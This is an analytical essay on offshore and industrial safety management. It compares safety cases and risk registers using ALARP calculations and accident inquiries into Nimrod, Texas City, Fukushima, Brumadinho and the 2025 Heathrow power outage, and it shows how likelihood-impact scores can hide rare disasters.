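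For the ALARP argument, the team considers adding a second shut-off valve, with its own detectors and control unit, which would stop nine in ten of the leaks that the first system misses. Over the platform's remaining 25 years, it would save 0.0023 × 0.9 × 25, or about 0.05 lives. At £2 million per life, that is worth about £100,000. If the valve costs £600,000, about six times the benefit, the company could at least argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

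Suppose an engineer notices that one control unit operates both the existing valves and the water sprays. If the valves usually fail because that unit has failed, the sprays will fail with them. The failures are then not independent, so it was a mistake to multiply 1 in 10 by 1 in 4. In the worst case, every fire from a continuing leak reaches the living quarters, which raises expected deaths from 0.0023 to 0.008 a year and makes the second valve worth £360,000. The company would struggle to call a cost of £600,000 grossly disproportionate to that. Its case against the valve might also fail without any calculation, if fitting a second valve is already recognised good practice.

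A register row for the same leak might read "gas explosion, likelihood 1, impact 5, score 5". Like the blowout score for the invented well, this score would stay the same if the company added a barrier, so it does not help anyone decide whether to buy the second valve. The row might list testing the existing valves as a task for its owner, but it would not specify how many failures are too many. The safety case is based on the shut-off system failing 1 time in 10. If the crew's tests show that it fails 1 time in 5, the expected number of deaths doubles, and the company can find this out before any gas escapes.

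The company then submits the case to the regulator. In the early years of the British regime, HSE's assessors sent companies written "issue notes", ranked by severity. By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample, almost 45% of the notes concerned engineering and 40% concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. Companies responded with new or modified equipment, more rigorous risk assessments and better fire protection for escape routes. The assessors also doubted the models and data behind many of the calculations, and found that the industry lacked meaningful performance standards for gas detection. An estimate like "1 time in 10" in the table may therefore have had little evidence to support it.

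Even after acceptance, the company has to revise the case when it changes the equipment, when the platform ages or when tests contradict the assumptions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* reports that HSE's first head of offshore safety expected companies to look for improvements as well as maintain the standard they had set. The requirements also carry a penalty that no row in a project register does. Mike Payne, who managed the safety team that BP Exploration set up after the inquiry, pointed out in the same article that failing to meet them could mean a shutdown.

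### Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents

The most encouraging figures come from HSE's 1995 evaluation, which compared the risk before and after companies' planned improvements in thirteen safety cases that contained enough data. Based on the companies' figures, expected deaths across the thirteen installations would fall from four a year to 1.19, or by about 70%.

These deaths are calculated rather than recorded, using much the same method as for the invented platform, and some of the work was still to be done. The companies also had an interest in showing that their plans would make a difference. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, so changes on the other ten together would save only about half a life a year. HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement, since companies had been making changes since Piper Alpha.

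Researchers from Aberdeen University, hired by HSE for the evaluation, tried to separate these causes by interviewing managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. The regulations came out of that report, so this is only weak evidence against them, but it does mean that a company might have improved without having to write a safety case. Managers at drilling companies doubted that rules prompted by a fire on a production platform were relevant to drilling. The Macondo blowout, which destroyed a drilling rig fifteen years later, suggests they were wrong.

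The researchers put the cost of the regime at roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over fifteen years, but it attributed only £1.1 billion of this to a lower risk of catastrophe. The rest, more than half the total, was to come from fewer ordinary accidents, even though the law was about disasters.

Accident records can't easily show whether safety cases work because disasters are so rare. Suppose an industry has 300 platforms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year. Over twenty years, the industry has a 45% chance of at least one disaster. If safety cases cut the risk by 70%, that chance falls to about 16%. Twenty years without a disaster is the most likely outcome either way, so it would be only weak evidence that the safety cases had worked.

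Researchers have mostly studied how to write safety cases. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, the safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that very little research has evaluated whether the practice as a whole works. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for HSE, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the claim that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. The review found mixed opinions about whether safety culture had improved. These findings support the claim that companies that write safety cases notice more hazards, which is the main thing a register like Macondo's lacked, but they are weaker evidence that fewer people die.

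The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared the American offshore rules with those of Britain, Norway and Australia. The American regulator had proposed a compulsory safety management programme in 1991, then left companies to adopt an industry standard voluntarily. When it tried again, an industry group that included BP objected. In a presentation at a workshop in September 2009, seven months before the Macondo blowout, the group compared the proposed rule to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and "costly to recover from!" The regulator made safety management compulsory only after the blowout.

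The Board concluded in 2016 that the new rule was still too weak. Companies had to carry out activities such as hazard analysis, but they did not have to reduce risk to a level like ALARP. Under the industry standard behind the rule, they were expected to reduce "unacceptable" risks but could decide for themselves which risks those were. The Board wanted companies to analyse every major hazard in writing, and it wanted a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the analysis before dangerous work began.

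The Board chose features of foreign systems that might have closed the gaps it found at Macondo, but that does not show that countries with those features have fewer disasters. It warned that no approach was a panacea and that a system that works in one country may need changes to work in another. Its best evidence is about what happens without an outside check. BP and Transocean had both put ALARP and other modern safety practices into their corporate policies, but neither company applied them at Macondo.

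Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She thinks their supporters have not provided evidence for them. In a 2014 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she pointed out that civil aviation has one of the best accident records of any industry and relies on detailed rules instead. She also cited SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson replies that the navy runs a few classes of similar submarines, whereas oil companies run many kinds of platform, often unique in design, so rules detailed enough to cover them all would be hard to write. This is a fair answer about submarines but a weaker one about airliners, which many different companies build and fly.

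In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson also claimed that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. The data he refers to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show that the regime reduced accidents either.

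### The Nimrod safety case

The strongest evidence against relying on safety cases comes from Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. Design changes between 1969 and 1989 had created this danger. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out.

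The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, finished only the year before. It took almost four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

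Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry's team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

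Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems (2009) accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised.

He attributed much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. But thirty years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rare one. The inquiry noted that anyone looking only at past incidents could have called Piper Alpha safe the day before it exploded, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The engineers at Macondo made a similar mistake when they judged a well control problem by those they had already experienced.

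Writing a separate safety case did not ensure that people focused on the worst hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had generally given minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote many of these cases, and he suspected that they made them long partly to justify their fees. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its case, and few of them knew it existed.

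The Nimrod safety case was probably unusually bad, and Wilkinson criticises Leveson for relying on it so heavily. But Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Witnesses described documents that outside experts had written to satisfy regulations, and audits that followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

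### The problem of confirmation bias

Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, which would affect even a company that did its work more honestly. An engineer whose job is to show that a platform is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks reviewers have the same bias, because they begin by reading a persuasive argument for the answer everyone wants.

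On the invented platform, the engineer needs a failure rate for the shut-off valves. She might have several years of test records and use the best ones, perhaps because a contractor has since repaired the valves. She has little reason to ask whether the valves share a control unit with the sprays, since the calculation already gives an acceptable answer. Neither choice is dishonest, but missing the shared control unit alone could make the risk look less than a third of its true size.

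Leveson prefers to give engineers a specific process. In a later message to the mailing list, Leveson argued that a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose which evidence to present. This seems too strong, because someone has to decide whether a corroded pipe has passed an inspection, and that person may also be hoping for a particular result. Wilkinson adds that prescriptive rules rest on their own safety claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe. If the people who wrote the rules missed a hazard, every company that obeys them will miss it too. Still, a rule that every shut-off valve must have its own control unit would have caught the fault on the invented platform, however optimistic the engineer was.

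Many supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli and colleagues consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

One remedy, recommended by *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is for a safety case to also examine why the system may be unsafe. Matthew Squair, an engineer who replied to Leveson on the mailing list, would have more faith in a case that argued the system was unsafe, and he wanted "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in the result. On the invented platform, a second team might get the drawings and a week to find a single fault that could disable two barriers. That team would have a good chance of finding the control unit, because its job would be to find a problem.

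John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two University of York researchers whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, suggested that a company should argue in its safety case that it has controlled the risks, rather than that the system is safe, and should list where it still needs to do more. The company can then acknowledge a weak barrier without contradicting its own conclusion.

Wilkinson relies mainly on the regulator to counter confirmation bias. He says the British and Australian regimes emphasise rigorous official challenge for this reason. The 588 serious issue notes that HSE had sent by March 1995 suggest that its assessors did more than approve what they received. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose staff did not read the reports. An independent challenger therefore also needs the expertise to find faults, the time to look for them and the power to stop the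 work.

Competent review of safety cases is expensive, and Leveson's criticism is most persuasive on this point. By her count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She doubts the American government could ever hire enough people able to judge any argument a company might make. She recalls a European regulator telling her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. A country that adopted safety cases without paying for competent reviewers could end up with paperwork like the Nimrod's for every platform.

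### Connecting the safety case to the register

Leaving catastrophic hazards out of a risk register may be unsafe even when the safety case is good, because the people who write the safety case often don't make the daily decisions about money and time.

Suppose the invented platform's shut-off valves are due for replacement in March. The maintenance team's register contains the row "valves arrive late, likelihood 4, impact 1, score 4". A manager sees a cheap, minor delay and postpones the job until the next planned shutdown, a year later. Meanwhile the safety case still uses a failure rate of 1 in 10, which was true only when the valves were new. Both documents may have been accurate when written, but the platform is now more dangerous than either suggests. The engineers who chose six centralisers at Macondo made a decision of this kind, and a separate safety case would have helped only if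 somebody had checked the decision against it.

Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases but called them "invaluable" and wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them. He recommended that each type of aircraft have one concise "Risk Case", supported by a single risk register and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He intended the new name to remind the writers that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the change of name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014).

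On the invented platform, a shared register would mark the valves as a barrier against a gas explosion. The row about late delivery would include a rule that an engineer must recalculate the risk before anyone postpones the replacement. The manager might still not read the rule or follow it, but he could no longer treat the delay as only a matter of cost.

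## The view that hazards are recorded but not acted on

Some disaster researchers think companies usually know about their worst hazards and record them, but don't act on them. If so, adding the missing hazard to a register like Macondo's would change very little.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites studies of major accidents which found that somebody in the company typically knew of the failures beforehand. The people making the decisions either were unaware of the warnings or did not act on them. It matters whether they saw the warnings because the two problems need different remedies. If a warning never leaves an engineer's computer, the company needs a better way to get it to whoever controls the budget, but that won't help if those people have already read it and set it aside.

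### Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, exploded on 23 March 2005 while workers were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to Claims Journal (2007).

The refinery's business plan for health, safety, security and the environment was dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion. It warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". It listed the mechanical condition of equipment, the inspection of safety-critical instruments, and the competence of operators and supervisors among its key process safety risks. CSB found that weaknesses in all three contributed to the explosion. The manager responsible for health and safety had written in an email on 20 February, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening."

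Nobody could have done much about the plan in eight days, but BP's executives had been receiving similar warnings for over a year. In March 2004 the company's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 safety audits from across BP, including one from Texas City, and reported that business units did not understand or address major hazards. In September a presentation to the leaders of BP's refining business put Texas City in the "high risk" category. Then the refinery hired consultants from the Telos Group, who surveyed 1,080 employees and reported in January 2005 "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's managers accepted the findings and in February presented them to two of BP's vice-presidents, along with the deaths of three workers in 2004 and the poor condition of the equipment.

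BP's response largely addressed other problems. The refinery's five-year, $150 million improvement programme dealt mostly with infrastructure such as docks, utilities and storage tanks, and included no specific request for the process units, where the explosion happened. After the deaths in 2004, managers introduced programmes to make workers follow rules. The refining business had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and reversed less than half of the cut after the head of the refinery objected. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only 33% of the actions recommended by its investigations of process safety incidents. Managers knew that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning on the unit that exploded, but they allowed the restart without repairing them.

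BP's safety vice-president for refining said the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the personal injury rate had improved. The refinery had told them in July 2004 that the rate was its "best ever". They were judging the danger of an explosion by a rate that counts injuries such as falls and cuts, although two of the site's three major accidents that year had involved process safety.

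So people with authority had a written record of the danger, which is strong evidence that omission is the lesser problem. It is less clear whether the board of directors had one too. Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's chairman, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and risk information.

Staff at Texas City also left a good deal unrecorded. The same unit had suffered eight earlier incidents involving its blowdown system, the drum and stack that released vapour into the open air. Staff did not enter three of them in any BP database and reported the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the unit's main tower rose above the range of its level transmitter in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. The general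 warning was on paper, but most of the details an engineer would have needed to identify the tower at risk were not. Reporting a release of flammable vapour as environmental is also similar to what the Macondo team did when it filed a well control problem under cost.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. The water knocked out the generators that powered the cooling system, and reactor fuel melted. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had reportedly calculated before the accident that a tsunami could rise far above the plant's defences, but the defences were still too low when the tsunami hit.

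*Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021) reports that TEPCO afterwards described an event of this size as beyond normal expectations, and so as a "Black Swan". The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term for an extreme event that people could not have predicted but later believe they could have. The term does not seem to fit here, because TEPCO had already calculated such an event.

Krausmann and Necci, who study industrial accidents for the European Commission, take from Aven and Krohn a list of three things people mean by a "Black Swan": an event unknown to science, an event unknown to one company but known to others, and an event the company knows about but judges to have a negligible probability. Krausmann and Necci accept only the first as a Black Swan. They argue that when a company dismisses a known event as too improbable, calling it a Black Swan hides the fact that somebody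 chose to accept the risk.

A tsunami that the company calculated but did not take seriously would be an event of this last kind. Hardy and Maguire write in *Organizing Risk* that TEPCO had not considered a tsunami a significant risk to the plant. TEPCO could have held that view even with an alarming estimate in its files. The engineers might have doubted the assumptions behind the estimate, such as where the earthquake would start. Such doubts can be reasonable, but they are a better reason to check the assumptions quickly than to leave the defences unchanged.

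A chemical plant in the Czech Republic is a clearer example of a company accepting such a risk. It had prepared for a "100-year" flood, one with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. In August 2002 the river Elbe rose 1.3 metres above that level, and the plant released over 80 tonnes of chlorine. A plant built to this standard and run for thirty years has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of meeting a worse flood, though the phrase "100-year flood" makes the danger sound remote. Krausmann and Necci add that historical records showed similar floods had already happened in the area.

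The Japanese parliament's commission called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and poor governance by all three. This is a problem for Wilkinson's hope that a regulator's challenge will make companies honest about their hazards. If the regulator is colluding with the company, a safety case could describe the tsunami hazard perfectly and still not lead either of them to act on it.

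### Brumadinho

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored wet waste from an iron ore mine behind a dam near the town of Brumadinho. The dam burst in January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

Vale's board set up an independent committee led by Ellen Gracie, a former judge of Brazil's Supreme Court. *Internal probe confirms Vale knew Brumadinho dam was unsafe* (Jamasmie, 2020) reports that the committee found the company had had information pointing to the dam's fragility since 2003, and that people had raised concerns at various times over the next 16 years. *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse* (Jasi) reports that the company also knew a collapse could kill many people. Vale therefore knew both the weakness and its consequence, the two parts of a register entry.

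At least one warning reached Vale's senior executives, including its chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman. It was an anonymous email about "dams at their limit", which they received a few weeks before the collapse. A congressional report, described by Insurance Journal (2019), found that Schvartsman told employees to try to identify the sender instead of investigating the claim. The phrase doesn't specify the Brumadinho dam, so he might not have learned which dam to inspect, but he could have asked which dams were at their limit.

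The committee called Vale's efforts to strengthen the dam "limited and ineffective", Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Peter Robertson, who chaired a separate panel of engineers, said Vale and its consultants knew the water level in the dam was high and were taking steps to lower it, according to Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019). Both accounts can be true. A company can work on a problem for years without fixing it before people die, and a register would show the response as "in progress" throughout.

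Vale appointed the committee itself and published only a summary of its report. This makes the report's criticism of the company more believable, though it would have been a good reason to distrust a report that cleared Vale. Vale's general counsel did not dispute the findings on this occasion, saying that the report had "no new facts, nor surprises", according to Engineering News' *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster*.

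The delay may have lasted sixteen years partly because each year the dam stood made it easier to believe that the people who had worried in 2003 were wrong. The Nimrod team thought its aircraft was "safe anyway" for the same reason.

### Heathrow's risk register

Heathrow Airport is the best example involving an actual risk register. The evidence from Texas City was a business plan, from Fukushima an engineering calculation, and from Vale technical information about one dam. The accident at Heathrow killed nobody, but it closed Europe's largest airport for most of a day, and an official inquiry compared what the airport and its electricity supplier had written down with what they had done.

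Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), traces the fire to a bushing, an insulated connector that carries high-voltage electricity into the transformer. Moisture had most likely got into the bushing. The substation lost all its power, as did 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow. The table gives the main entries that Heathrow and National Grid, the transformer's owner, had already made.

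| Whose record | What it contained | What had happened by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National Grid, July 2018 | Moisture in the bushing at the highest of the company's warning levels | Nobody had replaced the bushing or taken the other precautions in the company's guidance |
| National Grid, 2022 | Fire suppression system not working | Still out of service |
| National Grid, July 2024 | A transformer fire "would not be suitably suppressed" | High-priority repair still outstanding; work planned by October 2025 |
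| Heathrow's risk register | Install a high-voltage ring, which could make it easier to move power around the airport | Not fully explored or implemented |
| Heathrow's risk register | Deal with the airport's inability to connect its supply points to one another safely | Not fully explored or implemented |

Heathrow had three separate connections to the grid and expected them to be reliable. *The Kelly Review* (2025), a Business Continuity Institute summary of the airport's own inquiry led by former transport secretary Ruth Kelly, reports that Heathrow treated the loss of one whole connection as a low-likelihood event. But each connection supplied different parts of the airport, and losing any of them would stop flights. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. If the airport could run on any one of them, it would close only when all three failed,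 a chance of 1 in a million. With Heathrow's actual arrangement, the chance of a closure would be about 3% (1 − 0.99^3).

According to Kelly's report, quoted in Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now*, it "was known within Heathrow" that losing one connection would suspend operations for a significant period. The airport's engineers had a plan for rearranging the power supply by hand, which they expected to take 10 to 12 hours, and it took that long. People outside the technical team knew much less about how long an outage could last or which systems it would affect. The hazard was in the register, but not all the managers who might have paid for a faster solution knew what the entry meant.

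Kelly's inquiry was less critical than NESO's. Airport Industry-News' *Kelly Review published investigating Heathrow's closure* reports that the inquiry found nobody had recently rejected a proposal to make the power supply more resilient, and that the upgrades delayed by the pandemic would not have prevented the closure. NESO thought that automatic switching between the power connections would at least have shortened the closure. The two findings don't really conflict, because managers would not have had to reject an idea that nobody had finished exploring.

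National Grid's failure was different, since there is no sign that anyone weighed the moisture reading and decided to accept the risk. Under the company's guidance, such a reading meant "an imminent fault", and the transformer should stay out of service until someone replaced the bushing or took other precautions. A technician's result went into an online system, but no one acted on it. In 2020 National Grid issued a clearer procedure for oil samples but did not require staff to check old results. It scheduled basic maintenance for 2021, 2022 and 2024 and postponed it each time for reasons that sound sensible, such as more urgent work elsewhere or a fault at a nearby substation. The transformer's overall ageing score was only 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means worn out, because the score excluded bushings.

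### Why writing a hazard down may change nothing

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the idea of "fantasy documents" to partly explain why organizations record hazards without acting on them. These are plans for disasters that nobody has much experience of controlling, such as a huge oil spill at sea or a nuclear accident that requires evacuating a crowded area. Such a plan might never work, but it reassures regulators, the public and sometimes its own writers that somebody is in control.

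Clarke's idea fits the Nimrod safety case well but fits Texas City badly, because a business plan that predicts a death within 18 months does not reassure anyone. Heathrow's plan for an outage was not a fantasy either, since the engineers carried it out in the time they had predicted. The idea explains why companies produce comforting documents better than it explains why they ignore alarming ones.

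Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, worries that staff will spend their effort on records that would protect them in an inquiry, which he calls "auditwork". In an essay published by the school, he contrasts a risk register with a surgeon's checklist. The surgeon uses the checklist during an operation, when a mistake could kill someone. A register also helps people manage risk, but auditors, regulators and investigators can use it afterwards to judge whether they did.

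At North Hyde, for example, National Grid's policy required extra checks for radio interference and heat every three months once the transformer's maintenance was overdue. Staff carried them out on schedule and found nothing of concern in December 2024. The next checks were due three days after the fire. The records would have satisfied an auditor, but the checks could not detect moisture in the bushing, only some of the problems that moisture causes. The Telos consultants had seen the same danger at Texas City, where they warned of a "check the box" mentality and of people ignoring a risk once it was ticked off.

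Power presents this as a subject for research, not a proven law. He accepts that well-designed checklists save lives, and the checks at North Hyde were not pointless just because they missed this fault. His argument suggests asking whether the person who fills in a register ever uses it to make a decision.

*The Risk of Risk Registers: Managing Risk is Managing Discourse Not Tools* (Budzier, 2011) argues that teams control risks by talking about them, and that a register can hinder this if people fill in the form instead of having the conversation. At North Hyde, one conversation between the technician who sampled the oil and the person who scheduled repairs might have been enough to prompt a repair. At Heathrow, a conversation between the engineers and the finance department might have shown that "power disruption" meant closing the airport for most of a day.

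Texas City is hard to reconcile with Budzier's thesis because BP constantly discussed safety there. In October 2004 the head of the refinery showed senior executives pictures of the workers who had died. The following month he and his managers showed the site's supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". These discussions focused more on whether workers obeyed the rules than on the pipes and instruments, so more discussion of the same kind would not have helped.

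Hardy and Maguire argue that recorded hazards weren't acted on because organisations treat risk as something experts can measure objectively, which gives some kinds of knowledge, and some people, more authority than others. The Telos consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the workers "closest to the valve". Executives could compare the injury rate with the previous year's, but they had no comparable figure for the workers' fear. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager, or someone in that role, similarly told managers that serious process accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

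### The hindsight objection

Investigators who read these documents after a disaster, as with the Macondo register, know which sentence to look for. A company that receives a thousand warnings a year doesn't have that hindsight, and it can't treat every warning as the start of a disaster.

Some writers have tried to show that warnings precede nearly all accidents. According to Krausmann and Necci, Baybutt reviewed 68 chemical industry incidents and judged all of them predictable and preventable, and Bridges reviewed 50 process safety events and found no Black Swans. Both reviews start from accidents, so they have the same selection problem as the Macondo register. They can show that accidents usually have warnings, but not how often a warning is followed by an accident.

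The plan's prediction that Texas City would "kill someone" is much less remarkable given the refinery's history. Managers told supervisors in November 2004 that 23 workers had died at the site since 1974, or about 0.77 a year. If the deaths were independent, the chance of at least one was about 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18. The real chance would be somewhat lower if several of the 23 had died together, or higher if the site had become more dangerous, as the three deaths in 2004 suggest. On these estimates, the prediction was more likely than not to come true through a fall or a burn, without any explosion. The plan's warning was justified, but it was not a prediction of the explosion that killed 15 people.

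The London auditors' review is a fairer test because it included units that did not explode. The auditors found leadership and accountability problems in 28 business units. If BP had treated all 28 as emergencies, it would have been treating most of the units it had audited that way, and only one of them later had the Texas City explosion.

At National Grid, 108 of 805 transformers were behind on maintenance in May 2025, within the 15% that the company's policy allowed. The previous fire in a working transformer of this type had been in 2013. One fire in about twelve years among 800 transformers is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per transformer per year. If overdue maintenance made a fire ten times as likely, the company could expect about one fire every nine years among all 108 overdue transformers. Knowing that a transformer's maintenance is overdue is therefore almost no help in predicting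 which one will burn.

The moisture reading was different because National Grid's own guidance already said that a result at this level justified taking a transformer out of service. Criticising the company for leaving it running therefore doesn't require hindsight. But the transformer ran for more than six and a half years after the reading indicated an "imminent" fault, and National Grid may have other transformers with equally bad readings that have never failed. The company has begun to check all its recorded oil samples. If it publishes how many had the highest reading and how many of those transformers failed, figures that accident inquiries rarely produce, engineers will know how much weight to give the warning.

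Texas City also stood out from other refineries before the explosion. By August 2004 it accounted for over 90% of the year's process safety losses in BP's refining business. In a comparison of 29 Gulf Coast refineries, its equipment was available for the smallest share of the time. Contractors who worked at several plants told the Telos consultants that they saw hazards there that they did not see elsewhere in the area. An executive who doubted the general warnings could have used these comparisons to decide which refinery to visit first.

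How a company should respond to an uncertain warning depends partly on the cost of finding out more. Imagine 200 warnings, one of which will lead to a disaster costing £1 billion. If fixing each problem costs £1 million, the company should fix all 200, for £200 million, even though 199 of the repairs will be unnecessary. If each repair costs £10 million, fixing everything would cost £2 billion, twice the cost of the disaster. But if the company could find out whether a warning was serious through a £100,000 inspection, it could inspect all 200 for £20 million and fix only the serious problem. In this example, ignoring all the warnings saves money only if repairs cost £10 million each and no cheap inspection exists, and even then the calculation leaves out any lives lost.

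The hindsight objection is therefore a strong reply to anyone who says BP or Vale should have known exactly what was about to happen. It is a weaker defense of companies that had specific evidence and an easy next step. Vale had 16 years to investigate one dam. Schvartsman could have taken an afternoon to reply to the email and ask for a list of the dams in the worst condition.

### Whether a written warning makes anyone accountable

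A defender of registers could answer that even an ignored entry is useful. Once the register lists a hazard and names its owner, that person can no longer claim ignorance, and the prospect of an inquiry may push people to act.

Written evidence helps after a disaster. NESO could identify the missed moisture reading because National Grid had kept it, and in July 2025 a British minister promised Parliament that his department and the energy regulator would "hold NGET [National Grid's transmission business] to account" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Jamasmie reports that Brazilian prosecutors charged Schvartsman and 15 others with homicide in January 2020. If Vale had kept no information about the dam, prosecutors would have found it harder to argue that the company's managers knew of the danger. However, the charges came a year after the deaths and did not establish guilt.

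It is harder to show that the prospect of blame makes people act sooner. Fear of blame may instead stop them from writing hazards down. The same Texas City plan that predicted a death also listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". A BP team that investigated a fire there in March 2004 had concluded that "bad news is not encouraged" and that the refinery's incentives might lead people to hide mistakes. The person who wrote to Vale's executives about its dams did so anonymously, and the company's response suggests that the writer had reason to fear being identified.

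Naming an owner in the register also does little good if the owner can't pay for the repair. The head of the Texas City refinery told his superiors about the condition of the plant, asked for money, and got part of it. A register would have listed him as the accountable person. The executives who set the 25% target had more power over the risk, but they would probably not have been listed as owners.

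Both British inquiries recommended closer follow-up. NESO wants energy companies to review outstanding problems regularly and take particular care with tasks that depend on someone remembering to do them. Kelly wants Heathrow's leaders to pay more attention to unlikely events with severe effects. A company could do both by sending every overdue action on a catastrophic hazard to someone who can fund the work or shut down the equipment, and requiring that person to explain any delay in writing.

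BP had received much the same advice before the explosion. In September 2003 its auditors told the Texas City refinery that overdue safety actions and "unaddressed major risks" should be "unacceptable to the Leadership Team". The refinery responded the following year with a programme that dealt mainly with worker behaviour.

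## Does scoring by likelihood and impact hide rare disasters?

In the invented register for an offshore well, a blowout scored 5 and a late delivery of steel casing scored 8. Assigning probabilities and monetary values to the entries helps show whether the scoring method is at fault.

### A delay and a blowout

Suppose a delay has a probability of 0.5 and would cost $10 million. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the cost, is $5 million. A blowout on the same well has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would cost $60 billion.

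| | Delay | Blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost | $10 million | $60 billion |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $6 million |
| Likelihood × impact on a five-by-five matrix | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The blowout has the larger expected loss, but the delay gets more than twice the score.

The blowout is 5,000 times less likely than the delay and would cost 6,000 times as much. In the scores, those ratios shrink to 4 and about 1.7. The cost ratio shrinks more because the top impact band starts at $100 million and has no upper limit, so a $60 billion loss gets the same 5 as a $100 million loss. Multiplying the two scores also has no good reason behind it, since the numbers 1 to 5 only rank the bands.

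The bottom likelihood band, which covers everything below 1%, has a similar problem. A blowout with a 1 in 200 chance has an expected loss of $300 million, and one with a 1 in 200,000 chance has an expected loss of $300,000. Both score 5, so a manager with money to spend on only one of the two wells couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

The two risks in the example are about the same size, which a reader could not tell from their scores of 12 and 5. Which one should come first depends on the probability of a blowout, and nobody can estimate that precisely enough to settle the order. If the true probability were 1 in 15,000, the blowout's expected loss would be $4 million and the delay would again rank first.

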